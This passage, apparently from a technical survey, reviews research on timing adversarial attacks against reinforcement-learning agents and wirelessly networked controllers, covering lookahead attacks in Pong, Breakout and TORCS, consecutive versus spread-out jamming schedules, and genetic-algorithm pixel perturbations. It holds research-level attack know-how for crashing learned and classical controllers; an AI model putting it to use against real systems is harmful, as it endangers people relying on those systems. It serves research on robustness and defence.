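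Trying every sequence therefore works only because $N$ is tiny. Sun and colleagues describe it as a simple way to generate the candidates and leave open the use of a better planning algorithm. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that attacks on critical moments often take prohibitively long to compute and that they assume an attacker who can reach the victim's input at any moment.

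### Results in Pong, Breakout and TORCS

Sun and colleagues compared their attack with the strategically-timed attack on the two Atari games and on TORCS. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. The table lists the settings and the number of attacked steps that each method needed to cause a similar drop in return.

| Task | Divergence function $T$ | $N$ | $M$ | Critical-point attack | Strategically-timed attack |
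|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Distance from paddle to ball × probability that the ball is approaching the victim's edge | 2 | 2 | 2 steps | 6 steps (9.0%) |
| Breakout | Distance from paddle to ball × probability that the ball is falling to the bottom | 2 | 2 | 2 steps | 5 steps (4.5%) |
| TORCS | Distance from the centre of the road | 1 | 3 | 1 step | About 80 steps (20%) |

In the Atari experiments, Sun and colleagues attacked A3C agents. They increased $N$ until the paddle missed the ball, which took at least two attacks in each game. The attack sharply reduced the return for cutoffs between 9 and 56 in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout.

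The percentages in the last column suggest that "two steps" refers to a single ball, not a whole game. If six steps are 9.0% of an episode of Pong, the episode lasts about 67 steps, whereas Kos and Song's games of Pong lasted about 1,250 frames. Sun and colleagues also describe their results for a trained attacker in the Atari games as attacks within "one life cycle". To make the victim lose a whole game of Pong, an attacker would need 42 attacks, two for each of the 21 balls the victim has to miss.

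The comparison with earlier work also looks better in the paper's introduction than in its experiments. Sun and colleagues say in the introduction that the strategically-timed attack requires 25% of the steps on "the same applications", but Lin and colleagues tested neither Breakout nor TORCS, and their 25% was an average over five games. When Sun and colleagues ran the older attack, it needed 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. In their tests, looking ahead reduced the number of attacks by a factor of 3 in Pong and 2.5 in Breakout. In a 67-step episode, the 25% figure would mean 17 attacks and a reduction by a factor of more than 8. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) repeats the one-step and two-step results without a new test.

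The difference is much larger in TORCS, at 1 step compared with about 80. Sun and colleagues' main TORCS victim used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions, so the preference gap could not be used with it. The 80 steps come from a separate A3C agent that they trained for the comparison, which could choose from seven steering positions.

### Straight roads and corners

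Sun and colleagues plotted both scores over one drive to see where the extra attacks went. The danger metric was high from about step 105 to step 135, as the car approached a corner, while the preference gap was high from about step 65 to step 95, on a straight road. Sun and colleagues explain that a car earns more reward on a straight road, so the victim strongly prefers to keep going straight, even though a single wrong turn there does little harm. Near a corner, the car is less stable and easier to crash.

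This is direct evidence for their objection that an agent can strongly prefer an action that hardly matters. It also explains how the count could reach 80. To strike in the corners with the strategically-timed attack, an attacker has to lower the cutoff, and the attack then strikes along the straight stretches too. However, the plot covers only one drive by one agent, so it can't show how often the two scores disagree in general.

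In Pong and Breakout, the two scores rose and fell together, so the preference gap was already a fair guide to timing. Some of the planner's advantage in these games must therefore come from something else, and one likely source is its choice of action. The strategically-timed attack induces the victim's lowest-ranked action. Because some of Pong's six actions duplicate others, that action could in principle have the same effect as the victim's preferred one. The planner would reject such an action because it compares predicted results.

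The planner also benefits from a hand-made measure of danger, $T$, while the strategically-timed attack has no information about roads or balls beyond what the victim's policy reveals. Sun and colleagues did not test a rule that used $T$ without looking ahead, such as attacking whenever the car is more than a certain distance from the centre. Their comparison therefore shows that the dynamics model and $T$ together beat the preference gap on these tasks, but not how much of the improvement comes from the dynamics model.

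### The first good moment may not be the best

Sun and colleagues describe the attack as one that guarantees the "optimal solution". The procedure gives no such guarantee, for two reasons.

The first concerns the choice of sequence. In the paper's text, the attacker picks the sequence that does the most damage, but the pseudocode returns the first sequence that passes $\Delta$. If 30 steering angles pass, the attacker uses whichever comes first in the list. An easy fix is to simulate all 200 angles and choose the most damaging one.

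Choosing the right moment is harder. The attacker strikes at the first step where some sequence passes $\Delta$, even if a much more damaging opportunity would come 20 steps later, because it looks only three steps ahead. The threshold $\Delta$ also stays fixed throughout the episode, whereas the optimal cutoff from the recursion changes. The critical-point attack is therefore still a fixed-threshold rule, though it uses a far better score.

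Sun and colleagues varied the cutoff $\Delta$ over 2,000 TORCS episodes and found that the attack did the most damage at about 0.82. They explain the same pattern in the Atari games by noting that a low cutoff lets the attacker strike when the deviation is small, while a high one makes it hard to find any moment that qualifies. The best cutoff depends on which opportunities are likely to come later in the episode, so in practice the attacker has to find it by running many attacks in advance.

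An attacker with a recording of the whole episode would not have to guess how it unfolds. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) uses recordings of programs playing the board game Go. Its attack searches a recorded game, backwards from the final position, for one position where a small alteration causes the program to make a mistake. A Go game has about 300 positions with about 150 possible moves in each, so even this search needs shortcuts. The attack also looks for any vulnerable position instead of the most damaging one, because one mistake can lose a game. A recording would help in a live episode only if that episode unfolded the same way.

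### How accurate are the predictions?

To test the planner in TORCS, Sun and colleagues computed the danger metric for every candidate steering angle at every step of one drive by the DDPG agent. They then tried the attacks in the simulator from the same starting conditions and recorded whether the car crashed. The planner predicted critical moments correctly 81.5% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attacks caused a crash. If 80% of them were harmless, a model that always predicted "safe" would be right 80% of the time. The figure also covers all angles and steps, but the attacker acts only on predictions above $\Delta$, which are the most likely to be overestimates, for the reason given in *At Human Speed*. A more useful figure would be the share of attacks chosen by the planner that cause a crash. The drop in average return suggests that this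 share was high at the best cutoff, and Sun and colleagues report that these attacks usually ended in a collision or loss of control.

The predictions also had to cover only a short time in fairly predictable environments. Pong and Breakout lack the random enemies that disrupted the enchanting attack in Seaquest, and the model predicts a single next state without accounting for chance. In a task where damage takes 50 steps to appear, the attacker would have to predict much further ahead, and errors would accumulate over those steps.

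The accuracy a model needs probably varies from task to task. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022), which uses a learned dynamics model to attack teams of agents, reports that a crude model did about as well as a good one. On a simulated four-legged robot, a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples gave attacks comparable to those from a model trained for 100 passes over a million. But that attack uses the model to choose perturbations. A false alarm does more harm to a planner that waits for one moment and then uses its whole budget.

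### What the attacker has to supply by hand

The divergence function $T$ is the most important part of the attack that isn't learned. Sun and colleagues first considered using the victim's reward as $T$, which would have made the method general, but the reward predictions became inaccurate as the horizon grew. They concluded that each task needs its own definition. Writing one is easy for Pong, where the danger is that the ball gets past the paddle. It would be much harder for a game like StarCraft II, where a bad decision may matter only minutes later. The same paper's antagonist attack, which trains a second agent to choose when to attack, is mainly meant to remove this requirement.

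Even with a sensible $T$, the attacker may end up helping the victim, because the metric takes an absolute value. Suppose the victim is about to drift to the edge of the road, and one steering angle would bring it back to the centre. The two end states are far apart, so the metric is high and the attacker may use its only attack to rescue the car. This should be rare with a well-trained victim, whose baseline is nearly always safe. Removing the absolute value would prevent it, because only an increase in danger would then count.

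The Atari attacks use another shortcut, which is that the attacker's model predicts the contents of the game console's memory, while the victims take in four images of 80 by 80 pixels. Memory stores facts such as the position of the ball, which $T$ needs anyway, and is much easier to predict than images. An emulator can supply these positions, but an attacker who sees only the screen would first have to extract them from the picture. To simulate the victim's next action, the attacker also has to show the victim's network an image, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how they get one from predicted memory. With $N=M=2$, this omission matters only for the second step of the baseline, since the attacker chooses every action in the other simulations.

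TORCS avoids the problem because the victim's input is already a short list of sensor readings, including the car's distance from the centre of the road. But the paper explains how to induce an action only for policies that give each action a probability, so it is unclear how the attacker forces an exact steering angle on the DDPG agent in TORCS.

### Learned models in later attacks

By 2025 attackers could learn a usable model from images. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that control simulated robots from camera images, without access to the victim's weights. The attacker trains a world model, a dynamics model that compresses each image into a short code, predicts the next code and the reward, and can turn the code back into an image. It then trains a network to generate perturbations, using simulated four-step sequences. The full attack needed 160,000 interactions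 with the environment, compared with roughly 4 million for two earlier methods that train an attacker by reinforcement learning. On a task where a simulated cheetah must run, it cut the average return from 859 to about 2.

This makes the critical-point attack's reliance on game memory seem less like a basic limitation. But Huang, Jin and colleagues use the world model only during training, to reduce the number of real interactions. Once the attack begins, the perturbation network alters every observation, with no lookahead to choose when to attack.

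Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, offer a replacement for the hand-made $T$. Their attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, about 6,000 steps in all, plus its own practice in a similar environment. From these it learns three things:

- a score $\hat c$ that separates the states in the safe recordings from the states that a learning agent reaches;
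- a stand-in policy $\hat\pi$ for the victim;
- a dynamics model $f$ that predicts one step ahead.

At each step the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the predicted next state look least safe:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big).$$

Here $o_t$ is the true observation. Since all three parts are neural networks, the attacker can follow the gradient for 25 small steps instead of testing every action. The attack beat every method with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own value estimates.

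This attack also perturbs every step. An attacker could add a trigger so that it perturbs only when the predicted danger exceeds a cutoff. That would give a critical-point attack that needs neither a hand-made $T$ nor access to the victim's weights. Fan, Jiang and colleagues don't test such a trigger. The danger score might also need changes, since they train it to tell two groups of states apart, not to measure how much harm a state leads to.

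Tree search would help with the other bottleneck, the number of sequences. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its simulations on the most promising branches. It uses the search defensively, to find the trigger of a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour planted in an agent during training and set off by a particular sequence of events. The search favours sequences that lower the agent's performance, but with a set probability it tries a random action instead, so that it doesn't miss an unusual trigger. An attacker could search sequences of "attack" and "leave alone" in much the same way, and so plan over more steps than exhaustive search allows.

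Other recent work treats world models as targets. *WMAttack* (2026) searches for effective attacks on agents that use a world model to make decisions. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies how an attacker could corrupt a world model's predictions, misleading every system that plans with it.

Research on attack timing has mostly moved from planning to training. In a 2025 paper on driving agents, Fan and colleagues describe recent attacks that limit the number of strikes so that the attacker has to learn when to use them. They note that these attackers are typically reinforcement learning agents themselves.

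## Is it better to attack in one burst or to spread attacks out?

An attacker who can interfere at ten time steps could use all ten in a row or scatter them across the episode. Sun and colleagues' planner always attacks at consecutive steps. For other attackers, the better choice depends on how quickly the victim recovers and on whether one strong attack can replace several weak ones.

### Dividing a magnitude budget over time

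In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues compare two attackers that alter the victim's actions. Both have the victim's weights and a copy of the environment for running simulations. The myopic attacker can change each action by at most $b$, and it chooses each change as if the victim would play normally from then on. The look-ahead attacker has a budget $B$ to divide over the next $H$ steps, so it can hold back at one step and push harder at another. At each time step it does the following:

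1. It copies the current state into its own environment and simulates the next $H$ steps.
2. At each simulated step, it looks for a change that makes the action worse, as judged by the victim's own network.
3. It reduces the sizes of these $H$ changes until they fit the budget.
4. It applies the first change to the real victim, subtracts its size from the budget, and simulates again with a horizon one step shorter.

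When the horizon reaches zero, the attacker gets a new budget and starts another window.

The reduction in the third step determines whether the attack comes in bursts. One version, called $\ell_1$ projection, subtracts the same amount from every size and sets anything below zero to zero. The other, $\ell_2$ projection, multiplies every size by the same factor. Suppose the simulated changes have sizes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the budget is 3. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, so the attacker uses its whole budget on the last step. If the attacker scales the sizes instead, and each new simulation gives the same sizes for the remaining steps, it uses about 0.67, 0.53, 0.42, 0.33 and 1.04 on the five steps.

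Lee and colleagues tested the attacks on Lunar Lander, in which the victim must land a simulated spacecraft. They used budgets of 3, 4 and 5 and horizons of 5 and 10 steps, with ten episodes per setting. The myopic attacker had $b=B/H$, so both attackers had the same total budget. With $B=3$ and $H=5$, the myopic attacker could change each action by 0.6 and had little visible effect, while the look-ahead attacker lowered the victim's rewards. With $B=5$, both did damage, but the look-ahead attacker did much more. It was also generally stronger on a simulated two-legged walker and three other simulated robots. The paper shows the rewards only as box plots, so the difference is hard to quantify. The advantage shrank at higher budgets, probably because both attackers were approaching the most damage they could do.

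In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, spreading the attack budget over time did more harm than concentrating it. They explain that enlarging the change to one action stops adding damage beyond a certain size, and that isolated attacks give the victim time to recover. In Lunar Lander, the concentrated attack tended to switch off the vertical thrusters, but the victim could often fire them again before hitting the ground. The spread-out attack kept pushing the victim until it could no longer correct its course. "Spread out" here means attacking continuously over neighbouring steps, so the nearest equivalent for an attacker who can interfere at only a few steps is an unbroken block.

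The attacker also divides each change among the victim's controls. With $B=4$ and $H=5$, it changed the lander's up-down control more than its left-right control in all but one of the episodes shown. In one episode, the lander touched down, took off again and hovered until the end, wasting fuel. From step 270 onwards, the attacker stopped changing the left-right control because pushing the craft sideways would no longer have lowered the reward.

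The attacker looks ahead less than the attack's name suggests. According to the pseudocode, the simulated victim always takes its normal actions, so the attacker never simulates the states that its own changes would lead to. It would have no reason to choose attack C in the earlier driving example, because C does no damage until attack D follows. The attacker also can't save its budget for long, because each window has a fresh one. With $B=3$ and $H=5$, a 300-step episode has 60 windows, and the attacker can move an attack by at most four steps.

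### Why consecutive jamming is optimal for some controllers

A jammer's budget is a number of steps, because it either blocks an update or doesn't. *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, solves the timing problem for a linear system whose sensor reports the state to a controller over a wireless channel at every step. The attacker can jam $n$ reports in each active period, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability. When a report is lost, the controller predicts the state from its previous estimate. The paper proves that jamming $n$ reports in a row does the most damage, whatever the system's parameters and whenever in the period the jamming starts.

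Consecutive jams cause more total error than isolated ones because the controller's error grows while reports are missing and drops to zero as soon as one arrives. Suppose the state doubles at each step, apart from the control input and random noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the controller's error is then 1 after one missing report, 5 after two, 21 after three and 85 after four. These variances add up to 112 for four successful jams in a row, 12 for two separate pairs and 4 for four isolated jams.

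Zhang and colleagues simulated this system with 20 jams per period and success probabilities of up to 0.35. One block of 20 jams did the most damage, two blocks of ten did much less, and evenly spaced jams did almost none.

The proof requires that every report arrives unless the attacker jams it. Li and Qin, in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Sequence with Energy Constraint Over Lossy Networks*, studied a channel that also loses reports by chance. A single block of jams still raises the average error the most, but only if it is in the middle of the period. This is probably because chance losses just before the block mean the error is already growing when the jamming starts, and losses just after it let the error keep growing. In one simulation, splitting the jams into two blocks of nine at opposite ends of the period did less damage than spacing them evenly when the channel lost more than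 about 55% of reports by chance.

The best schedule also depends on the attacker's goal. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling with Energy Constraint over Packet-Dropping Networks* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives a separate schedule for an attacker that cares only about the error at the end of the period. That error depends on how long ago the last report got through, so the attacker has a reason to save its jams for the end.

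### Controllers that choose their own update times

These results are for controllers scheduled to receive an update at every step. A self-triggered controller instead sets the time until the next update after each one. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained such controllers by reinforcement learning. The controller chooses a command and holds it for one to eight ticks, where a tick is the shortest interval allowed. If the predicted next state looks unsafe, a safety layer replaces the command with one from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that applies a fixed linear formula to the state. The safety layer then requires another update after one tick.

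The controllers learned to wait when the system was near its balance point and to update often when it was in danger. An LQR that updated at the same average rate, but at fixed intervals, lost control of all three test systems within about 2.4 seconds on average. So the timing of missing updates can determine whether a system stays under control, even when the number missing is the same.

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon and colleagues ask how few ticks a jammer must block to crash a self-triggered controller. They measure how far the system is from its balance point with a Lyapunov function, $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$, which is zero at the balance point and grows with distance. The matrix $P$ sets how much each part of the state counts. They assume that $V$ shrinks after every update that gets through. The smallest number of blocked ticks that can cause a crash, $N^*$, then satisfies

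$$N^*\;\ge\;\left\lceil \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G_1}\right\rceil .$$

Here $V_0$ is the value of $V$ when the attack begins, and $V_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest value of $V$ on the edge of the safe region. $G_1$ is the largest factor by which one blocked tick can multiply $\sqrt V$, which measures the distance from the balance point. The outer brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

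Each blocked tick multiplies $V$ by at most $G_1^2$, and updates that get through only reduce it. After $N$ blocked ticks, $V$ is at most $V_0G_1^{2N}$, and the system can't crash until this limit reaches $V_{\text{crit}}$. Solving for $N$ gives the bound.

For Pendulum, where the task is to balance a rod upright, $\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)$ is 3.29, so $V$ must grow about 27-fold. $G_1$ is 1.22, so $2\log G_1$ is about 0.398. Dividing 3.29 by 0.398 gives 8.3, which rounds up to a bound of 9 ticks, or 0.45 seconds. The bound is 3 ticks for CartPole, a cart that balances a pole, and 5 for Quadrotor2D, a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

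Haroon and colleagues compared these figures with results from an attacker that blocks one run of ticks from the start, attacking an LQR that updates every tick. This attacker needed 30 ticks to crash 95% of episodes on both Pendulum and CartPole. On Quadrotor2D, 80 ticks crashed only 91%. The gap is large partly because the bound assumes that every tick pushes the system in the worst direction. The bound also gives the fewest ticks that could work from an average starting state, while the experiment measures how many ticks crash almost every episode.

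The bound may not hold for the learned controllers. It requires $V$ to shrink at a guaranteed rate after each update, but *Learning When to Act* attributes the controllers' long waits partly to short-term violations of this requirement. The bound also relies on a linear approximation of each system.

A corollary shows that, for a fixed number of blocked ticks, one unbroken block gives the highest upper bound on $V$. This resembles the theorem of Zhang and colleagues but is much weaker, because their theorem compares the expected damage of different schedules, while the corollary compares only their proven upper bounds. A schedule with a bound of $27V_0$ could reach only $5V_0$, while another with a bound of $20V_0$ reaches $15V_0$. The corollary therefore does not prove that a burst does the most damage to a self-triggered controller.

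### What the learned jammer does

Haroon and colleagues trained a DQN attacker against four fixed controllers for each system: the LQR and three learned controllers whose training rewarded long waits with weights of 1, 6 and 14. At each decision, the attacker either lets the next update through or blocks the channel for one to eight ticks. It is rewarded for increasing $V$ and for causing a crash, and penalized for jamming.

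Two fixed rules served as baselines. The periodic attacker blocks four ticks at every other decision, regardless of the state. The greedy attacker simulates one blocked tick and blocks the next eight ticks if $V$ would rise. In practice, it blocks almost continuously.

The table gives the average blocked time in seconds, counting only episodes that ended in a crash. Brackets show the crash rate where an attack was known to fail in some episodes. The learned attacker crashed every controller in every episode.

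| System and controller | Mean time between updates | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 0.05 | 1.40 (3%) | 1.08 (87%) | 1.14 |
| Pendulum, weight 1 | 0.28 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum, weight 6 | 0.40 | 1.99 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Pendulum, weight 14 | 0.38 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| CartPole, LQR | 0.04 | no crashes | 0.89 (95%) | 0.88 |
| CartPole, weight 1 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
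| CartPole, weight 6 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| CartPole, weight 14 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor2D, LQR | 0.04 | 1.99 | 2.07 (58%) | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor2D, weight 1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Quadrotor2D, weight 6 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Quadrotor2D, weight 14 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

Against the LQR on Pendulum and CartPole, the learned attacker struck at the first tick and kept jamming until the crash. The greedy rule behaves much the same way and blocked about the same number of ticks. Training made the attacker more reliable than the greedy rule, which failed in 13% of Pendulum episodes and 5% of CartPole episodes. An attacker that jammed from the start would have done about as well on these two systems.

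On Quadrotor2D, the learned attacker instead typically let one tick pass, then split its jamming into an average of 1.79 blocks. It crashed the LQR every time with 0.76 seconds of jamming, while the greedy attacker failed in 42% of episodes and needed 2.07 seconds when it succeeded. However, the learned attacker still blocked about 91% of the ticks, so its schedule was close to a single burst with a short gap.

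Haroon and colleagues attribute this result to the drone's several ways of failing: it can tilt too far, drift too far sideways, or leave its permitted range of heights. The command that the motors hold during the attack probably matters too. If the attacker lets a strong correction through and then blocks the channel, the motors keep applying that correction long after it should have stopped. An attacker who blocks the channel immediately may instead freeze a fairly harmless command. This would explain why a brief gap helps the attacker, but the experiments don't test it.

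The case for gaps is stronger against learned controllers. On CartPole and Quadrotor2D, the periodic attacker needed less blocked time than the greedy one against all six learned controllers. A controller that updates rarely may do little to correct the system during a gap, so the attacker saves energy while the system keeps drifting. In one CartPole episode, the learned attacker waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell at 0.56 seconds. The greedy attacker jammed throughout and took 0.64 seconds to make it fall, while the periodic attacker took 1.32 seconds. Spreading out the jamming can therefore save energy but delay the crash.

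The CartPole comparison for the controller with weight 6 is less reliable than the others, because the pole fell in 31% of that controller's episodes without any attack. On Quadrotor2D, the learned attacker also did worse than the periodic one against two controllers. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to its reward function, which rewards any increase in $V$, however small, and so encourages constant jamming near the balance point. Training therefore does not guarantee that an attacker will find the best schedule, even on a system with only six state variables.

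Against the Quadrotor2D controller with weight 14, the learned attacker crashed the drone in every episode, even when the attacker's observations were noisy or left out the drone's velocity. It needed 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming in these tests, compared with 0.92 seconds for the periodic attacker.

### Spending early or saving for a last move

In the jamming experiments, the attacker is penalized for each tick it jams but has no fixed budget. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) gives its adversary a budget for the whole episode and shows it how much is left. The method aims to train agents that avoid rare disasters, so the victim learns alongside the adversary instead of keeping a fixed policy. The adversary can change the probabilities of the victim's possible next states but can't add states that were impossible before.

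When an outcome occurs, the budget is divided by the factor by which the adversary multiplied its probability. Suppose the budget is 25 and the victim has a 2.5% chance of slipping into lava. The adversary can multiply that chance by four, to 10%. If the victim slips, the budget is divided by four and falls to 6.25. If it doesn't, the budget rises slightly, to about 27, because the adversary had made that outcome less likely.

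The test was a small grid in which the victim starts close to lava and has to walk around it to a goal that is also near lava. Over 300,000 episodes, the adversary was most active at the start, with budgets of both 25 and 100. Godbout and colleagues also describe three patterns in individual episodes:

- The adversary spends everything at the start and pushes the victim into the lava.
- It spends everything at the start and fails, and the victim carries on undisturbed.
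- It spends much of its budget at the start but saves some, then uses the rest near the goal to push the victim right next to the lava.

In the third pattern, the adversary made the victim's preferred move more likely when the victim was far from danger. Godbout and colleagues suggest that this lets the adversary recover some budget. This is doubtful because the budget rises only when an outcome that the adversary made less likely happens anyway. On average, the budget after a step equals the budget before it, whatever the adversary does. The adversary may instead be bringing the victim to the next dangerous spot, or its learned policy may just be imperfect.

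These examples come from one small grid, so they can't show which pattern is best. They do show that a single early burst can be a mistake when an episode has two dangerous places, because an adversary that uses all its attacks at the first has none left for the second.

### Which systems favour a burst?

Bursts work best on unstable systems in which the victim can quickly undo an isolated attack. In the linear example, where the state doubles at each step, four consecutive jams do 28 times as much damage as four isolated ones. If the state halved at each step, the burst would still be optimal but would do only about 22% more damage. Preventing long bursts can therefore protect a controller. *Effects of Jamming Attacks on Wireless Networked Control Systems Under Disturbance* (2018) shows that the average state stays bounded if the attacker can't keep up high-power jamming for many steps in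 a row.

A burst is worth continuing only until the damage is irreversible, as when two consecutive attacks make the paddle miss the ball in Pong. The best schedule for a whole game may therefore be a series of short bursts, one for each ball. Against a team of agents, the attacker may also do better to target a different agent with the next attack.

Gaps between attacks are more useful when the victim corrects itself slowly or can be made to fail in several ways. Infrequent controller updates do not by themselves make gaps useful. The learned Pendulum controllers waited up to 0.4 seconds between updates on average, yet continuous jamming still used less energy than periodic jamming. A jammer facing an unfamiliar controller would have to test both kinds of schedule or learn to decide from the state when to pause.

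## What does the genetic algorithm search, and what picks the frames?

In *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a genetic algorithm searches for the pixels to change and the values to give them, but it has no part in the timing. A fixed cutoff on the entropy of the victim's action probabilities picks the frames (time steps) to attack, much like the threshold rule of Lin and colleagues. An attacker could also use evolutionary search to compare many schedules, because it needs a score for each candidate but no gradient.

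### A score that shows whether the action changed

This is a black-box attack, but the attacker can show the victim's network any image and read the action probabilities. An attacker watching the victim play would see only the chosen actions.

Let $o$ be the action the victim would take in state $s$ without interference. The attacker scores a perturbation $d$ by the probability of the best other action minus the probability of the original one:

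$$F(d)=\max_{j\neq o}\pi(s+d,\,j)-\pi(s+d,\,o).$$

Suppose the victim was about to move right, and the perturbed image gives it probabilities of 0.44 for left, 0.41 for right and 0.15 for staying still. The score is 0.44 − 0.41 = 0.03. A positive score means that some other action has a higher probability than the original, so a victim that always takes its top-ranked action will do something else. A victim that picks its actions at random according to the probabilities would still move right 41% of the time.

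Qu and colleagues chose this score because earlier attacks measured how far the whole set of probabilities moved, which can be a poor guide to whether the action changes. If a perturbation lowers the original action's probability from 0.97 to 0.40 and raises three others to 0.20 each, the probabilities have moved a long way, but the victim still takes the original action. The score is −0.20, so the attacker keeps searching.

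### How the genetic algorithm finds the pixels

Each candidate lists the horizontal position, vertical position and brightness change of every altered pixel. With 84 × 84 positions and 256 brightness levels, there are about 1.8 million options for one pixel and about $10^{25}$ for four. The idea comes from image classification, where the One Pixel Attack used a related evolutionary method to choose a few pixels, according to the 2026 survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* by Dong, Wang and colleagues.

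On each frame it attacks, the attacker does the following:

1. It generates 10 random candidates and scores each one by querying the victim's network.
2. It keeps the best 20%, which is two candidates, unchanged. This is selection.
3. It makes four new candidates by crossover, which joins the first part of one list to the last part of another. Crossing (20, 31, 255) with (64, 70, 0) after the first number gives (20, 70, 0).
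4. It makes four more by mutation, which adds small random amounts to the numbers in an existing candidate.
5. It scores the new generation of ten and repeats the process.

The search stops as soon as a candidate has a positive score. If none does within 400 evaluations, or roughly 40 to 50 generations, the attack on that frame fails.

It's unclear how much evolution contributes, because Qu and colleagues did not compare the genetic algorithm with another search method, such as 400 random guesses. Dong and colleagues see this problem across research on evolutionary attacks, where studies often change the scoring, the query limit and the way they describe a candidate all at once, making the algorithm's effect hard to isolate.

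Four hundred queries are also a lot to fit between two moves of a video game. The attacker can save time with a warm start, which puts the best perturbation from the previously attacked frame into the first generation. Qu and colleagues compared warm and random starts on four randomly chosen frames from each game, with ten runs of each type. Warm starts were generally much faster, and on several frames a random start took far longer or never succeeded. In some cases the old perturbation worked without any search.

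Each input contains the last four images, so neighbouring inputs share most of their content. Starting the search from an earlier perturbation could help less when attacks are rare, because the attacker may have to reuse one from a hundred frames earlier. In *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), Qu, Ong and Gupta developed three ways to carry perturbations over from earlier frames. These often cut the computation time to nearly zero.

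### The entropy rule

Before starting any search, the attacker decides whether to strike at all. It queries the victim once with the unaltered frame and computes the normalised entropy of the $m$ action probabilities:

$$\zeta=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\log p_i .$$

The result is 1 if all actions are equally likely and close to 0 if the victim gives one action nearly all the probability. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first term contributes 0.030 and the other three contribute 0.046 each, for a total of 0.168. Dividing by $\log 4$, about 1.386, gives 0.12. An attacker that strikes when the result is below 0.2 would strike here. If the probabilities were 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the result would be 0.68 and the attacker would wait.

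As with the preference gap, the reasoning is that a confident victim is probably at a moment that matters. In Qu and colleagues' Pong example, the entropy was low when the ball was close to the paddle and near 1 when it was far away. The rule also has the same main weakness, which is that the score covers only the current frame.

Entropy can also mislead when several actions do the same thing. Two of Pong's six actions move the paddle up. If a victim is certain to move up but splits its probability evenly between the two, its entropy is 0.39, and an attack with a cutoff of 0.2 would skip the frame.

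The rule also picks the frames that are hardest for the genetic algorithm. When the victim's action probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the search starts from a score of −0.96, whereas a less certain victim might switch actions after a small perturbation. The attacker may therefore need more queries on each chosen frame, but it attacks far fewer frames. With a limit of 400 evaluations per frame, attacking six frames takes at most 2,400 evaluations, while attacking all 535 frames of a game could take 214,000. The entropy checks add one query per frame.

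### Results on six Atari games

Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained with four algorithms on each of six games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q\*bert and BeamRider. One algorithm was DQN. The others, PPO2, A2C and ACKTR, train networks that output action probabilities directly.

Qu and colleagues first varied the number of altered pixels from one to ten. In most games, four or fewer were enough to fool the victims almost completely. A single pixel cut the score by more than half for all four Breakout agents, and two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score in Q\*bert from 10,000 to 0. These results provide little evidence about sparse timing, because the cutoff was the average entropy over all frames and a large share of frames probably fell below it.

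The next experiment used four pixels and varied the cutoff. In Breakout, the scores of the PPO2, A2C and ACKTR agents fell to 0 once the cutoff passed 0.3. In Q\*bert, the cutoff had to exceed 0.6 before every agent scored below 2,000 points. Cutoffs below 0.2 led to fewer than 50 attacked frames in Breakout and fewer than 100 in BeamRider.

The sparsest attack, in Breakout, changed one pixel in an average of about six frames per game and cut the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Qu and colleagues report this as about 1% of frames, based on an average game length of 535 frames. The count is more informative than the percentage because the agent loses one of its five lives with each missed ball, and successful attacks shorten the game. With the same cutoff, the attacker changed 27 frames for the PPO2 agent and also cut its score sharply.

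These are low numbers for a rule without lookahead. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Breakout, their planner needed two attacks to make an A3C agent miss one ball, and the strategically-timed attack needed five. If Qu and colleagues' games covered all five lives, 27 frames is about five per life and six frames is just over one. The comparison is rough because the victims and perturbations differed and some lives may have been lost without an attack, but it suggests that the victim can matter as much as the timing method.

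We don't know how much of the damage came from good timing, because Qu and colleagues did not compare their attack with one on the same number of frames chosen at random or by the preference gap. Scores generally fell as the cutoff rose, but a higher cutoff also means more attacks.

### Why the same cutoff treats DQN differently

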